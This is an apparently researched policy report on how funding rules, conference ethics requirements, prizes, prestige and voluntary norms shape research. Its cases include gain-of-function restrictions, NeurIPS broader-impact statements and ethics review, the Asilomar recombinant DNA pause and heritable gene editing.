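US policies have differed in which research they restrict. In 2014 the White House named three kinds of virus and two properties, which made it fairly easy to tell which projects to pause but left out every other pathogen. P3CO covered any pathogen with pandemic potential, so somebody had to judge that potential. In 2026 the government dropped lists and covered almost any agent that can harm people, animals, plants, food or equipment. The policy now separates dangerous research from ordinary research mainly by the phrase "significant negative societal consequences", which includes, for example, a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

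The policy's test for "potential" gain-of-function research is whether experts would expect the result "with a non-trivial likelihood". Careful scientists could easily disagree about whether a 2 percent chance is trivial. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that researchers can't always predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do experiments.

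The penalties make the policy's vague wording matter more. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say no each year. A researcher who reports a harmless project loses some months to a review, but one who fails to report a project that officials later judge dangerous may lose all current federal funding and be barred from federal life science grants for up to five years. The university may face the same penalties. A cautious university will therefore discourage borderline proposals, and the policy will probably deter a good deal of research that it doesn't prohibit.

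### The case for and against restriction

Supporters of a moratorium start from how many people an accident could kill. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for one year on a deadly, transmissible flu virus had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the number of people such a pandemic might kill and got an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The upper figure is a 0.1 percent chance of 1.4 billion deaths. If it is even roughly right, almost no scientific result could justify the work.

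Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these estimates used accident rates from laboratories much less secure than his own. By his calculation, an accident leading to onward spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. That is hard to believe, because calculations like this treat several small probabilities as independent, when one bad habit in a laboratory can defeat several safeguards at once. The lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also uncertain, because it relies on thin accident data. Still, even a toll a thousand times smaller than their lowest figure would be two expected deaths per laboratory-year, and most people would want a very good reason to accept that risk.

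The benefits are even harder to estimate. Supporters say the experiments help scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics answer that a virus in nature may become dangerous by a different route from the one in the laboratory, and that safer methods can provide much of the same information. The P3CO group's verdict on the two bird flu projects counts against the second criticism, but the group was judging whether a method could answer the researchers' question, not whether the question was worth the risk.

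Most organisations that oppose the restrictions say they accept some oversight. The AAMC, which represents US medical colleges, argued in a joint letter that guidance and safety standards could stop improper projects "without hampering valuable research". Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research on how to detect, prevent and treat disease.

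Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the 2026 policy's "vague wording could complicate, not clarify, the rules", according to the opening of the *Science* report, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Lipsitch, one of these supporters, thought the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice. Gronvall said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The suspension of the tuberculosis and antibody projects gives her claim some support, though it predates the policy and the new review body could still lift it.

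### How earlier security rules affected research

The best numbers on how security rules affect pathogen research come from an earlier episode. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed laws that required laboratories holding certain dangerous agents to register and tighten security, and required people who handled the agents to pass government background checks. Many microbiologists predicted that researchers would leave the field.

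In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (2010), Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the two laws didn't cover. After 2002, the number of papers on both regulated agents rose, as did the number of authors and the rate at which new authors arrived. Research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. Authors entered and left the field faster than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*.

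But each paper cost much more.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

An anthrax paper cost 5.7 times as much as before, and an Ebola paper 2.3 times as much. The cost of papers on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover, also rose about 1.5-fold, so part of the increase had other causes. Dividing by that factor leaves a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola. If the rules caused all of the remaining increase, they made the research much more expensive without driving researchers away.

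The inference that regulation caused the higher costs has since drawn criticism, mainly because funding also surged. NIH's spending on defence against biological weapons rose from tens of millions of dollars a year before the attacks to well over $1 billion a year by 2003. There was no such surge for *Klebsiella* research. If funding for a subject quadruples and the number of papers doubles, papers per dollar fall by half, even without new rules. Some of the new money also paid for secure buildings, training and vaccine development, which produce few papers at first.

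It isn't possible to say how much of the extra cost came from the rules, and it is just as hard to credit them with the rise in papers and authors. Researchers did accept background checks and locked freezers when a great deal of money came with them. The gain-of-function measures came with no such money, so they may reduce the number of researchers even though the earlier laws did not.

### The missing study of the moratorium

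No study seems to have isolated how the 2014 pause, or any later measure, affected how much gain-of-function research scientists produced or what they studied instead. The evidence consists of project counts and statements by people who were affected or feared they would be.

The pause's effect on publications is hard to measure, partly because so few projects stayed paused. If each of the 11 would have produced two papers a year, which is a guess, the pause removed 22 papers a year. Scientists publish thousands of papers on influenza every year, so a loss of 22 would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation. Furman and colleagues could measure the stem cell shortfall because American researchers were writing hundreds of papers a year that built on a small set of discoveries.

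An evaluator could instead follow individual scientists, comparing those on the 11 paused projects with those on the 10 that NIH exempted, but the two groups would probably have differed even without the pause. NIH chose the exemptions, presumably because those projects seemed more urgent or less dangerous. Five of the exempted projects were on MERS, a recent disease that was attracting growing interest. By 2020, COVID-19 had also changed the work of nearly every virologist in both groups.

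The 2025 suspension may be easier to study, because it affected more projects and many were on tuberculosis, a large field in which NIH left plenty of similar projects alone. An evaluator could compare the later papers of tuberculosis researchers whose projects were suspended with those of colleagues whose similar grants continued. This would show what happens to scientists whose grants stop, but not how many others chose a safer topic after reading about the suspensions.

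### Private money and foreign laboratories

The federal government mostly controls this research through its grants. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations, and all American funding for it, would need new legislation. Universities that receive federal life science money must look for such work among their privately funded projects and report it once a year. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. They are warned that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal money later, but this gives little incentive to a company that never planned to apply.

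This gap mattered in 2022, when researchers at Boston University reported combining parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus. NIH officials said they would have expected to hear about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIH because it had paid for the experiment with its own money, although NIH grants had helped pay for some of the tools the researchers used.

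Scientists can also move to purely computational research, including the design of new forms of biological agents, which the ban does not cover unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The ban applies once somebody proposes to make the designed agent with federal money.

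A US funding rule can affect foreign laboratories only if they want US funding. NIH moved the money for two bird flu projects to other work. One was Fouchier's, so an American rule changed what a laboratory in Rotterdam did for several years. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for all life science research in countries of concern, including China. This ensures that American taxpayers don't pay for a dangerous experiment there, but it also means that NIH can no longer threaten to withdraw a grant if a laboratory there goes ahead with one. NIH's support for Fouchier's project has also since ended, so it no longer has any influence through that grant.

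## Ethics requirements at conferences and journals

The US funding rules on dangerous pathogens did not cover the coronavirus experiment that Boston University paid for itself. Journals and conferences can influence such work because academics want to publish no matter who funds them. Editors can require extra material before accepting a paper, such as a statement about possible harms, a completed checklist or the computer code behind the results, and they can send the paper to an ethics reviewer. In AI the most important venues are large annual conferences, which review full papers much as journals do.

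Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that conferences and journals usually receive a paper after the work is finished, whereas university review boards and funders can step in before a project starts. A venue's rule can therefore change what people study only if they consider the rule when choosing their next project. They have little reason to do that unless they expect it to affect acceptance.

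### The NeurIPS statement of 2020

In early 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, told authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. A very theoretical paper could state that the requirement did not apply. Reviewers were supposed to check whether the section was adequate, but the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of it.

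NeurIPS also started an ethics review that year. Technical reviewers could flag a paper, and if it was otherwise strong, it went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. Thirteen papers got that far, or about one submission in 700. According to the programme chairs' account, reprinted in the blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), the chairs rejected four of these papers on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset. They presumably accepted the other two without conditions, but didn't say so.

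Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022) that NeurIPS could not reject papers solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The chairs' account is better evidence. The confusion may come from the promise about the statements, which protected authors from rejection for a poor statement but not for unethical research.

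### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable". Even among theory papers, where leaving one out was easier to justify, 75 percent included some kind of statement.

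Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, against 3.6 times for words meaning "negative". Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude, but it agrees with Nanayakkara and colleagues' closer reading of 300 statements, which found that some authors left out negative effects altogether or denied that there were any. The most common concerns in that sample were bias (24 percent of statements), robustness (21 percent) and privacy (19 percent). Only 6 percent discussed effects on jobs.

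A few authors took the task very seriously. OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, and won one of the conference's best paper awards. Some of its authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

Most researchers seem to have spent little time on their broader impact statements. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on their statement, and more than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Others valued having to reflect on their work. The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media, so the percentages could be well off, but they fit the short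 statements that Ashurst and colleagues found. Researchers who think reviewers ignore the statement won't choose a different project to write a better one.

### The checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The 2021 programme chairs explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed these issues (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). Authors now had to fill in a checklist on responsible research, which included a question on whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. They could answer "no" without being rejected for it. Any such discussion had to fit within the page limit. The chairs had raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but authors could use the extra page for another experiment instead.

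Once the section became optional, most authors stopped writing one. Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers of 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion of it in only 32.9 percent. They also read a dozen of the remaining papers and found none that the search had missed. That is a small sample, but even if a fifth of the remaining papers had discussed the subject in other words, the total would have been only 46 percent.

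In 2020, by comparison, 90 percent of accepted papers had a statement. So perhaps half or more of the authors who wrote one that year did so because they had to. Part of the drop may have occurred because NeurIPS asked only about negative effects in 2021, and some authors may have thought they had none to report. Still, one year of compulsory statements did not create a habit that lasted after the requirement ended.

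### Changes to the research itself

The 2021 papers give some idea of whether authors changed their research as well as their text. Liu and colleagues read 231 of the impact statements closely. In 26 of them, the authors proposed a way to reduce the harm they had described, and they had carried one out in only five. Authors often left the problem to users of their method or to future research.

Even those five may not have been real changes. In one, the authors cited the environmental cost of training large models as a harm and presented their own faster algorithm as the remedy. They would almost certainly have developed a faster algorithm anyway, so this looks like relabelling.

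Ethics reviewers also mostly asked for more text. In the 96 reviews from 2021 that Liu and colleagues could read, reviewers recommended adding material two thirds of the time and removing something 6 percent of the time. In one exception, a group agreed to replace Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. They explained that they had used it only because an earlier paper had. The review changed how they did their research, but not their topic. Almost all of the 96 reviews were of accepted papers, and reviewers may have asked for bigger changes in the 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews are not public.

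No study seems to have tested whether the NeurIPS rules moved researchers from one topic to another. This would be hard to test because NeurIPS introduced the rules for everybody at once. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had no such requirement in 2020, but it is a poor comparison because the same people submit to both conferences. If the NeurIPS rules had put researchers off a topic, ICML would have lost those papers too. An evaluator could instead compare a sensitive topic, such as face recognition, with a less sensitive one. But in June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would not sell face recognition to the police, at least for a time, so a fall in research on it could have had other causes.

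The rules may have had more effect indirectly. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS review as a reason. An internal review can stop or change a project before it starts, which a conference can't do. Luccioni and colleagues ran the NeurIPS review, so they had some interest in crediting it.

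### How often ethics review stops a paper

In 2021 NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethical concerns. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chairs accepted eight of these on condition that the authors address an ethical problem, and all eight were eventually accepted. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds. They rejected about three quarters of all submissions for other reasons, so a researcher choosing a topic that year could safely have ignored the ethics review.

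Whether a paper got flagged also depended largely on which committee read it. To test how consistent its reviewing was, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. If one committee flagged a paper, the chance that the other did too was about 13 percent. Ethics reviewers then disagreed about whether there was an ethical problem in about a quarter of the papers that two of them read.

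NeurIPS accepted 16 percent of papers flagged for ethical concerns, compared with 25.6 percent of all papers. Some reviewers had flagged papers they simply disliked, for instance because the authors had presented the results badly, so the lower rate is not necessarily a penalty for ethical problems.

The number of flags grew with the conference. NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers out of 13,321, or 3.77 percent, down from 4.37 percent the year before. Its ethics chairs took the falling rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In the main track, where the rate fell from 3.48 to 3.20 percent, a change in the flagging rules may explain the drop. Reviewers in 2022 could flag a paper without naming a concern, and did so for 80 of the 362 flagged main-track papers, but in 2023 they had to name one. Without those 80 papers, the main-track rate rose from 2.7 to 3.2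 percent.

The chairs have a better case in the separate track for datasets and benchmarks, where the flag rate fell from 25 to 11 percent. Authors there may have learned to document consent and privacy properly. But submissions to the track also more than doubled that year, so the rate may have fallen because the newcomers sent in less sensitive data.

Ethics review at computational linguistics conferences has had similar results. The Association for Computational Linguistics' *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) record 391 flagged papers at its main conference, of which 75 needed a full ethics review and four received a recommendation to reject. Its North American chapter (NAACL) accepted seven papers conditionally in 2021. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the conditions were mostly clarifications, for example of how the authors had handled research on human subjects.

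### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist, but not a section on broader impact. If a paper omits the checklist, NeurIPS rejects it without review. The conference's handbook, NeurIPS (2026), tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harms. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but can't reject it. In extreme cases the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is, and they can withdraw a paper's published status later. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process".

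NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Few authors are likely to break this rule, because someone who develops a better way to track moving objects, for example, can truthfully present it as general computer vision.

ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but its template includes a stock sentence for authors with nothing particular to discuss. ICML's *Research Ethics* policy, adapted from the NeurIPS code, also requires authors to make a "reasonable effort" to identify risks that come directly from their methods or data. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors to agree to a code of ethics and encourages, but does not require, a short ethics statement. In computational linguistics, ACL Rolling Review uses a checklist based largely on the NeurIPS one.

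The same conferences enforce other rules much more strictly. ICML automatically rejects papers that reveal their authors' names or break the formatting rules. If a reviewer neglects their duties, ICML may reject every paper that person has submitted, and NeurIPS has a similar rule. So organisers are willing to use rejection to change behaviour, but they have mostly chosen not to use it against authors who reason poorly about the effects of their work, perhaps because they would have to defend each judgement.

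The requirements haven't visibly deterred authors from submitting. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

### Rules that changed conduct

Medical journals had much more success with a rule about clinical trials. In September 2004 a group of leading editors, including those of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced they would publish a trial only if it was in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. Registration makes it harder for a drug company to hide a failed trial. It also makes it harder to pick a more flattering result afterwards, because the registry entry states what the researchers plan to measure.

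The rule took effect in July 2005, and trials already under way had until September to register. Deborah Zarin and colleagues counted entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, between May and October of that year. The total rose 73 percent, from 13,153 to 22,714. Some of the increase came from a one-time backlog of older trials, but such a large jump around the deadline is hard to explain without the rule.

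But registering a trial is easier than sticking to the plan. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half were adequately registered before they ended. Of those that were, 31 percent had some discrepancy between the main outcome in the registry and the one in the paper. Editors could have spotted many of these cases by checking the registry.

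NeurIPS had a success in 2019, when it began asking, but not requiring, researchers to share the code for accepted papers. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, report that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, up from less than half in 2018. Researchers were already sharing more code for other reasons, and Pineau and colleagues had no comparison group, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the policy. A link to code also doesn't guarantee that the code runs.

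Stanford University tried a requirement closer to the NeurIPS statement, but applied it at the start of a project. Applicants for grants from its AI institute had to describe the risks their research posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read each description and could ask for changes, and the institute released the money only after the panel had finished. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who designed the process, report that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

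With so few respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. Respondents might also have wanted to please the institute that paid them. Still, more than half reported some change to the research design, while only five of the 231 NeurIPS statements described a remedy the authors had carried out. The two measures differ, so the gap is only suggestive.

### Cost, checking and sanctions

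These requirements differed in how much work they created for researchers, how easy compliance was to check, and what happened to those who didn't comply.

| Requirement | Work for the researcher | What a checker can see | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS impact statement, 2020 | Usually under two hours | Whether a statement exists | None for a weak statement |
| Trial registration, 2005 | Filling in a form | The entry and its date | No publication in the leading journals |
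| NeurIPS code policy, 2019 | Tidying up existing code | Whether the code exists and runs | None |
| Stanford review, 2020 | A statement, sometimes revisions | The plan and any changes to it | No grant money until the review ends |

Impact statements took little effort to write, so effort can't explain why so many authors wrote so little. The bigger problem was that good statements were hard to tell from bad ones. An editor can look up a trial's registration date in a minute, but two experts may read the same paragraph about surveillance and disagree about whether the author has thought hard enough, as the NeurIPS ethics reviewers often did. Without a clear standard, a conference can't fairly punish authors for weak statements.

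The code policy shows that a penalty isn't always necessary. Authors gain from sharing code because other researchers can build on it and cite them. They get no such reward for being candid about the harm a method could do, and they may worry that it will annoy a reviewer. A rule that goes against authors' interests probably needs a penalty, and therefore a standard that people can check.

Considering risks early helped at Stanford, but it isn't enough by itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list their project's risks when applying for a grant. Very few mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.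 At Stanford, the panel supplied some of that expertise.

The medical journals also had the advantage of acting together. If they rejected a company's unregistered trial, the company could publish it elsewhere, but in a journal that fewer doctors read. AI researchers have better alternatives. They can submit a rejected paper to another leading conference a few months later, and NeurIPS allows them to post a paper online before submitting it. Rejection matters much less if other researchers are already reading and citing the paper.

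The successes of trial registration and code sharing show, at best, that venues can change how researchers work and what they disclose. Neither policy was meant to change which topics people study, and a cancer researcher who registers a trial is still studying cancer. A conference that wanted to promote safety this way could require something checkable, such as the results of a named misuse test for any model that the authors release. That would get some people to do a little safety testing, but it would not move them into safety research.

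### Tracks that attract work

A venue can also try to attract papers on a topic by giving it a separate track, with its own call for papers and reviewers who know the subject. This lowers another barrier to switching topics, the risk that reviewers will think the new topic unimportant. A track demands little of the conference and imposes no requirements on researchers. Prizes for work on a chosen topic similarly use recognition to attract papers.

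The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has run special tracks on safety at its annual conference. The 2023 track was on "safe and robust AI", and AAAI added "responsible" to the name in 2024. In 2025 it replaced that track with one on AI alignment, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A count of papers in tracks with "alignment" in the title would rise from zero in 2025, but many of those papers could have gone into the earlier tracks, and others would have gone to the main conference or a rival one.

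Submissions to the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS rose by 118 percent between 2022 and 2023, from 447 to 976, while submissions to the main track rose by 19 percent. Even with growth this rapid, it is hard to tell how much the track increased work on datasets. Papers that moved from the main track widen the gap twice, by raising one growth rate and lowering the other, and papers that would otherwise have gone to a specialist journal are counted as new research. Demand for benchmarks was also rising as language models improved, which may explain some of the growth.

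A better test would follow the authors for several years, as an evaluator could with recipients of the Alzheimer's grants. But comparing authors whose papers narrowly got into an alignment track with those whose papers narrowly missed would measure only the effect of acceptance. It would miss the effect of the track's existence, which might have encouraged both groups to start working on alignment.

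### Work that nobody submits

A venue's rules apply only to work that somebody wants to publish there, and companies often don't need publications the way academics usually do. Companies still submit a lot of research to conferences. Ashurst and colleagues found that 6 percent of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020 came only from industry and another 32 percent came from companies and universities together.

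OpenAI wrote the longest impact statement of 2020 for GPT-3. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a technical report that withheld the model's size, training data and training methods. No conference's rules applied, because OpenAI had not submitted the report to a conference. If venues made their rules much stricter, companies could submit less, and the work they held back would probably include the research the rules were most meant to cover.

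## Prizes, prestige and voluntary restraint

A company can skip a conference whose rules it dislikes, but most researchers need the good opinion of their colleagues, who decide whom to hire, cite, invite and nominate for medals. Researchers therefore tend to move toward topics where they expect recognition and away from work their peers condemn, even if nobody has offered them money or written a rule.

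### Prizes and the growth of topics

A prize might draw researchers to a topic by signalling that careers can be made there, or it might put them off if they conclude that the best work has already been done. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) tested which happens more often, using 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007.

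Prizes go to people, so Jin and colleagues had to link them to topics. They counted a topic as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it, which gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each one with five topics from the same discipline that had won no prize but had grown in the same way in each of the ten years before the award. The match had to hold on six measures, including papers, citations and new researchers. They then calculated

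gap = log(size of prizewinning topic) − log(average size of its five matches)

Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing about 40 percent more papers than their matches (a gap of 0.335 in natural logs, and *e*^0.335 ≈ 1.40).

| Measure, ten years after the prize | Prizewinning topics compared with matches |
| --- | --- |
| Papers | +40% |
| Citations | +33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | +25% |
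| Scientists continuing to publish on the topic | +55% |
| New entrants | +37% |
| Star scientists from across the discipline | +47% |

Almost half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time. NIH's targeted grants, by contrast, mostly attracted established researchers.

More NIH money doesn't seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues could trace NIH grants for 2,853 of the topics. These topics had no more NIH funding than their matches before the prize, and their funding stayed flat afterwards, yet they outgrew the matches. But these data cover only one funder, and private foundations may well have responded to the prize.

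### Do prizes cause growth or predict it?

Jin and colleagues don't claim that prizes caused the growth. Matching on past growth can't remove topics that were about to grow quickly for reasons that experts on a prize committee could see but that didn't show up in publication counts.

The timing suggests that some of this happened. The gap opened in the first year after the prize, and researchers must have started many of that year's papers before they knew who had won. Growth was also largest for prizes that rewarded recent work, perhaps because recent topics have more left to discover, with or without a prize.

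On the other hand, the topics showed no unusual growth in the ten years before the award, so foresight could explain the whole gap only if committees were very good at picking topics just before they took off. The gap also widened, from 17–30 percent after five years (depending on the measure) to 25–55 percent after ten, as one would expect if a prize gradually drew people in.

An older case gives better evidence of causation. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held yearly competitions for farm technology from 1839 to 1939. For some of that time it rotated the prize categories on a fixed schedule, so it couldn't choose whatever was already popular. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas found that the prizes still drew more competitors and seemed to improve the quality of patents, and that medals mattered more than money. This evidence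 comes from makers of farm equipment, but scientists probably care about medals at least as much.

Prizes probably cause part of the 40 percent, but nobody knows how much. The effect is also unreliable for any one topic, since only 60 percent of prizewinning topics outgrew their matches.

Prizes cost little compared with research grants, so even a small effect on a field's direction could be worth the money. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and found that together they pay out about $64 million a year. A single NIH call for proposals can cost $25 million.

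A funder can't buy prestige directly. New prizes can acquire it, since half of the 99 prizes date from after 1980 and a third from after 2000, but Agarwal and colleagues think that acquiring it is becoming more expensive. They also found that computer science has few top prizes for its size, so a new one there might have less competition for attention.

Most prizes are poorly designed for steering research. Only three of the 99 are for early-career researchers, and of the 91 that pay money, only four set any conditions on how winners spend it. Winners also tend to move on to new topics afterwards, according to earlier studies that Jin and colleagues cite, so a prize may attract other researchers to a topic that the winner then leaves.

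### What happens when a star dies

The movement of outsiders into fields after scientists' early deaths suggests that prestige can also keep people out of a topic. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, examined this movement using 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It defined a small field around each scientist's papers with the same PubMed algorithm that Myers used, then compared it with the fields of similar scientists who were still alive.

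After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the field, while everyone else published about 8 percent more. Many of the additional papers came from newcomers, drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Deaths are much closer to random than prizes are, so this is stronger evidence of causation than the prize study.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. The stars probably weren't keeping them out by blocking papers and grants, since very few were editing a journal or sitting on an NIH review panel when they died. After a star's death, though, fewer outsiders entered when the star's former collaborators held those posts or controlled much of the field's funding, or when the field was especially close-knit.

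A funder's call for proposals may therefore fail because outsiders expect to be unwelcome. The funder could offer more money to overcome this, but choosing reviewers from outside the leading group would cost much less. It is also hard to argue that the stars had been keeping out only bad work, given the highly cited newcomers. Still, 8 percent is a modest change, and most fields carried on much as before.

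### The recombinant DNA pause

Leading scientists have also used their standing to pause research. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment using recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

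In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the paused recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976.

Nobody is known to have broken the pause, although any laboratory with the right enzymes and skills could have, and the first to do so would have had a head start with the most powerful new method in biology. The method also had commercial value. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and later earned more than $200 million from it.

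The pause was easy to keep. It lasted seven months, covered only some experiments and applied to everybody, so nobody lost ground to a rival. The few laboratories that could do the work knew one another, and most depended on NIH funding. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the technique and gave up more than almost anyone.

Researchers found the later rules harder to keep once competition grew. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

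In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to regulate recombinant DNA research and passed none of them, though a few cities wrote their own rules. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH funding. NIH began relaxing them in the late 1970s, when the feared accidents had not happened.

Asilomar, the usual example of scientists restraining themselves, redirected very little research. Biologists changed how they did recombinant DNA experiments and then did many more of them.

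### Heritable gene editing

The norm against editing heritable human genes requires more restraint because it has no end date. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to the practice. Scientists could still edit embryos in the laboratory.

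In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Breaking the norm against such editing took little more than a trained embryologist, a willing clinic and a few couples, so hundreds of teams could have done it.

He Jiankui seems to have expected fame. In their application for ethical approval, his team predicted that the work would surpass the invention of in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize. Many people had condemned IVF at first too, so he could hope that his colleagues would eventually accept his work. An ambitious scientist can thus break a norm out of the same desire for recognition that leads most scientists to follow it.

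Several American scientists had heard about his plans beforehand. Some told him privately that they disapproved, but none raised a public alarm. Peer disapproval is a weak deterrent if peers don't voice it publicly until the experiment is over.

His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a specific crime in China. Dozens of other countries had banned the practice before his case, and since 2015 the US Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

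By late 2025, no team other than He's had announced a gene-edited baby, but companies had started to take an interest in embryo editing. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study it and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless the research showed it was safe. A company that sells to parents depends less on other scientists' opinions of it than a professor does.

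Most gene-editing researchers work on treatments for existing patients because patients and drug companies want those treatments, and they probably would do so even without the norm against creating gene-edited children. How well the norm has worked depends on its purpose. A norm that keeps 99 percent of researchers away from a topic is very effective at steering a field, but it may still fail as a safeguard, because a single scientist was enough to produce gene-edited children.

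### Mirror life

Scientists who oppose mirror life are trying to establish a norm against creating it while nobody is yet able to do so. The proteins in natural organisms consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that natural predators might be unable to eat it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts.

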